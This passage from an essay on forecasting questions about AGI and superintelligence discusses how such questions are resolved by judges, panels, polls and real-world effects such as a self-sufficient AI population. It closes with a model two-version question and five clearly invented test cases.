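If the forecast probability that Bostrom will have affirmed AGI rises steadily between 2050 and 2100, it reaches 50% in about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts. On that assumption, both groups expected AI to pass the tests 10 to 17 years before he affirmed AGI. This fits the worry that a fixed list of tests is easier to satisfy than an informed person. But the groups were small, with at most 15 experts answering about Bostrom, and the two questions did not have exactly the same respondents.

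A named judge might also die, refuse to answer or start using the term differently. Bostrom was born in 1973, and the tournament included forecasts for 2100. Any question that could stay open that long needs a replacement judge, who may have a different idea of AGI.

Written rules limit a judge's discretion but do not remove it. *Mantic Monday* describes a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power, whose rules covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, this could include his being stuck in an elevator for half an hour during an important meeting. On Kalshi, another prediction market, a staff member decides such cases. With thousands of markets to settle every month, strange cases are bound to happen. A question about superintelligence is likely to produce many of them, because nobody has seen the event before.

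### Panels and polls

A panel makes the result less dependent on one person. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" that would use its own judgement to settle questions that no other source can answer. The proposal suggests that an established forecasting group such as Samotsvety could do similar work. A council could estimate things that no statistical office publishes, such as how much scientific work AI does without human help. It could also reject a system that had passed every test through narrow training.

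If five panel members each have an 80% chance of judging a case correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. This benefit disappears if they all make the same mistake. For example, if all five assume that "humans" means the average adult, they will agree with each other and still give the wrong answer to a question about the best experts. A panel therefore needs a written definition as much as a single judge does.

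The choice of panel members can also affect how a question resolves. Under Metaculus's early rules for weakly general AI, the question's author had one of the three votes and chose the people who held the other two. An author who wanted a particular answer could have picked experts likely to give it, though the rules required the author to choose in good faith.

A question can also be resolved by a poll open to anyone, rather than by a panel. One market on Manifold depends on monthly polls of the site's users about whether AGI exists and, from September 2024, whether superintelligence does. The polls leave both terms undefined, except that the system need not be able to act in the physical world. Counting starts in the first month when more people answer yes than no about AGI, and the market resolves to "no" if the superintelligence poll takes seven months or more to reach the same result.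 When the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that weak AGI existed.

Such a poll is easy to settle, because anyone can count the votes. But it measures how people use a word, and the result can change as the word becomes more fashionable or as different people vote. Using the first month with a majority also favours an early date. If 45% of users think that a superintelligence exists, and a random 100 of them vote each month, the chance of a "yes" majority in a given month is about 13%. Over 12 independent monthly polls, the chance of at least one "yes" majority is about 82%, even if most users never think that a superintelligence exists. Requiring a two-thirds majority, or a majority in three consecutive polls, would largely solve this.

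### Effects in the world

Forecasters can avoid measuring intelligence by asking about its consequences. An essay in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, proposes forecasting when there will be a "completely self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems and machines that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

That would require AI systems to operate robots that repaired power stations, mined quartz, made silicon wafers, etched them into chips and built data centres. The AI systems would also have to find new sources of energy and materials as familiar ones ran out. According to the essay, such a population could arrive within five years and will more likely than not arrive within ten, by early 2036.

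This milestone makes disagreements easy to see. Two people may agree that AI will soon do "virtually all cognitive tasks" but imagine very different systems. They are unlikely to misunderstand each other about whether AI could run a chip industry alone. The milestone is also closely related to the danger that interests the essay's author, because AI systems that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would soon shut down too.

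Nobody can run the test directly, so a judge would have to infer the result from how much of the work people still do. The essay predicts a period when AI will do most of the research and robots much of the labour, but when it will be unclear whether the few remaining human workers could be replaced.

The date for self-sufficiency also depends on how widely companies use AI, because human engineers might still run power stations after an AI system becomes capable of doing so. The essay treats this dependence as an advantage, because its author expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate within a couple of years of being able to. A forecaster who expects laws or construction to take longer should give a later date for self-sufficiency without changing the date for superintelligence.

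AI systems could also become self-sufficient before they are superintelligent. Humanity already sustains itself, though the average human is not superintelligent, and a large enough population of AI systems with roughly human ability might do the same. Sustaining growth for centuries would probably take discoveries far beyond current science, but maintaining a power supply and building some more chips might not.

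A question can also combine a definition with required effects. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* requires an ASI to appear and be directly responsible for significant and disruptive social, political or environmental change, all within six months of the first AGI. A company's press release is therefore not enough to resolve the question. But "directly responsible" will be hard to judge if a government uses an ASI's advice to start a war, since people made the decision. The deadline also excludes a superintelligence that its owner keeps in a laboratory for seven months.

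A question based on effects usually works best with a definition that counts any intellect, including enhanced humans. A sudden jump in economic growth or medical discoveries could come from AI, enhanced scientists or both, so a judge who needs to exclude humans also has to investigate who did the work. Self-sufficiency is an exception, because it requires a world without people, which rules out enhanced humans.

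Some effects of superintelligence would prevent anyone from settling the question. Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 30% chance that superintelligence arrives before a deadline, and that in a third of those cases no market would survive to pay her. That leaves a 90% chance that the market survives, including a 20% chance that it survives and superintelligence arrives. She should therefore trade at about 22% (20/90), although her forecast is 30%. A survey that pays people simply for answering would avoid this distortion.

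### Current questions are about AI

Live questions about superintelligence exclude enhanced humans by their wording. The Metaculus question by casens is about "superintelligent AI", and Manifold's series about ASI is about machines. Metaculus' *Will artificial superintelligence precede the achievement of longevity escape velocity* is about whether ASI will arrive before medicine extends life faster than people age. The median forecast was 90% in November 2025. Neither the titles of these Metaculus questions nor Manifold's rules mention enhanced humans.

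The word "AI" excludes a genetically enhanced person but leaves unclear whether brain emulations, implants and human-AI teams count. Emulations may not matter much to Metaculus forecasters, who in October 2026 gave only a 0.5% chance that mind uploading would happen before AGI. Teams could matter much sooner, because people already work with AI every day. Without a rule about teams, a company could announce a superintelligence that depends on hundreds of employees to plan its work and correct its mistakes.

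### A model question in two versions

A question can use tests for most of the work and leave a panel to decide the cases they can't settle. Here is one possible wording: *When will a candidate first outperform the best human teams of 2026 in at least 90 of 100 cognitive domains?* It would have these rules:

1. In each domain, ten leading specialists work together on 20 tasks during 2027. All of them were adults on 1 January 2026, and they use only tools that were on sale then. An independent archive keeps the tasks and their work secret.
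2. A candidate attempts ten of the tasks in each domain, with no more time than the specialists had. The other ten are spares, in case someone has published a solution since 2027.
3. Nobody outside the candidate may divide up a task, correct mistakes or choose between answers.
4. Judges compare the candidate's work with the specialists' work without knowing who did which. The candidate wins a domain if the judges prefer its work on at least nine of the ten tasks.
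5. If the candidate includes people, ten ordinary people of the same period, with the same tools and knowledge, must fail the test.
6. A panel of seven, each with a named successor, decides whether the candidate is eligible and has followed the rules. Five must agree.
7. The official date is the day the candidate finishes the last task.

The fixed date stops the standard from rising, as in Google DeepMind's definition. The specialists have to do their work in advance because they will grow old. Someone who turned 18 on 1 January 2026 will be 67 in 2075, so a live contest that year would favour the candidate. The rule about ordinary people has a similar purpose. By 2075 an average chemist may know things nobody knew in 2027, and that alone should not make her a superintelligence.

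A question could interpret "virtually all" as 90 domains out of 100, and "greatly exceeds" as winning at least nine tasks out of ten in a domain. Together these thresholds are stricter than they look, because a candidate that beats the specialists 90% of the time, with each task independent, will reach nine wins in only about 74 domains. It needs a true success rate of about 95% to have a good chance of passing, and 97% to be almost certain of it. A question writer who wants a 90% success rate to be enough should require about 70 domains instead.

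The specialists' work would be expensive. If each task takes a team one week, the whole set takes 20,000 person-weeks, or about 400 person-years. Using 20 domains would be cheaper, but a developer could more easily prepare for the likely subjects.

The two versions differ only in which candidates can enter:

| Candidate | Artificial-only version | Any-intellect version |
|---|---|---|
| AI system, with any number of copies | Eligible | Eligible |
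| Brain emulation, with any number of copies | Eligible, because it runs on chips | Eligible |
| One to ten people, enhanced or not | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Living neurons grown in a laboratory | Not eligible | Eligible |
| Person with a brain implant | Only the device, tested without the person | Person and device together |
| People working with a separate AI | Only the AI, tested alone | The AI and the people, tested separately |

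Both versions exclude human-AI teams. If the any-intellect version accepted them, ordinary people with a very good AI would probably pass long before anyone else. The difference between the two dates is meant to show the effect of counting biological minds, but it would then mostly show the value of human help.

### Five cases

Suppose five candidates take the test over several decades. The years and scores are invented:

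| Year | Candidate | Domains won | Artificial-only | Any-intellect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2041 | Five managers directing an AI | 95 together, 81 by the AI alone | No | No |
| 2058 | Woman with a brain implant | 92 together, 38 by the device alone | No | Yes |
| 2062 | One genetically enhanced genius | 17 | No | No |
| 2069 | Ten genetically enhanced specialists | 91 | No | Yes |
| 2075 | 5,000 copies of an emulated chemist | 93 | Yes | Yes |

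The version of the question that counts any intellect resolves in 2058, and the version that counts only artificial ones resolves in 2075. The any-intellect version would resolve in 2069 without the woman with the implant, or in 2041 if teams counted.

The managers' AI already outperforms the specialists in most domains, but the managers are still needed for the last 14. The question is about when a mind can outperform the best human teams without help from another kind of mind, so under both versions it stays open until an AI can do without the managers. A company might fairly complain that its product had outperformed those teams 17 years before the any-intellect version resolved, but that product includes five people.

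The lone genius fails both versions because she has had time to master only 17 domains, though she may be the most intelligent person who has ever lived. A question writer who wants to count her should test how quickly candidates learn unfamiliar subjects instead of requiring them to beat teams of specialists in nearly every field.

The ten enhanced specialists pass only the any-intellect version, and they pass it only if ten ordinary people of 2069 fail. If the ordinary people also won in 90 domains, better education and newer tools would be enough to explain the result.

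The emulated chemist passes both versions because the artificial-only version classifies candidates by substrate. If it classified them by how the mind is organised, the emulation would not be eligible and that version would still be open in 2075. The question writer therefore has to state how candidates are classified, even if emulations seem unlikely.

The rule about implants is the least satisfactory. If the woman wore her device as a headset instead of having it implanted, she would count as a person working with a separate AI, and the any-intellect date would move from 2058 to 2069. Surgery alone should not change the date by 11 years. A stricter rule could treat every implant as a separate AI, but it would exclude someone whose brain and device could no longer work without each other. Until such people exist, the stricter rule seems better, because the current one would let a company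 make an ordinary human-AI team eligible by operating on the people in it.

Every version of this question also depends on someone agreeing to take the test, but a company might keep its best system secret, or a government might forbid the system's entry. One solution is to let six of the seven panel members declare that an AI would pass, based on what it has done in the world. Running a chip industry without human workers would be strong evidence, though the panel would still have to check that the AI's abilities extended to most of the other domains.
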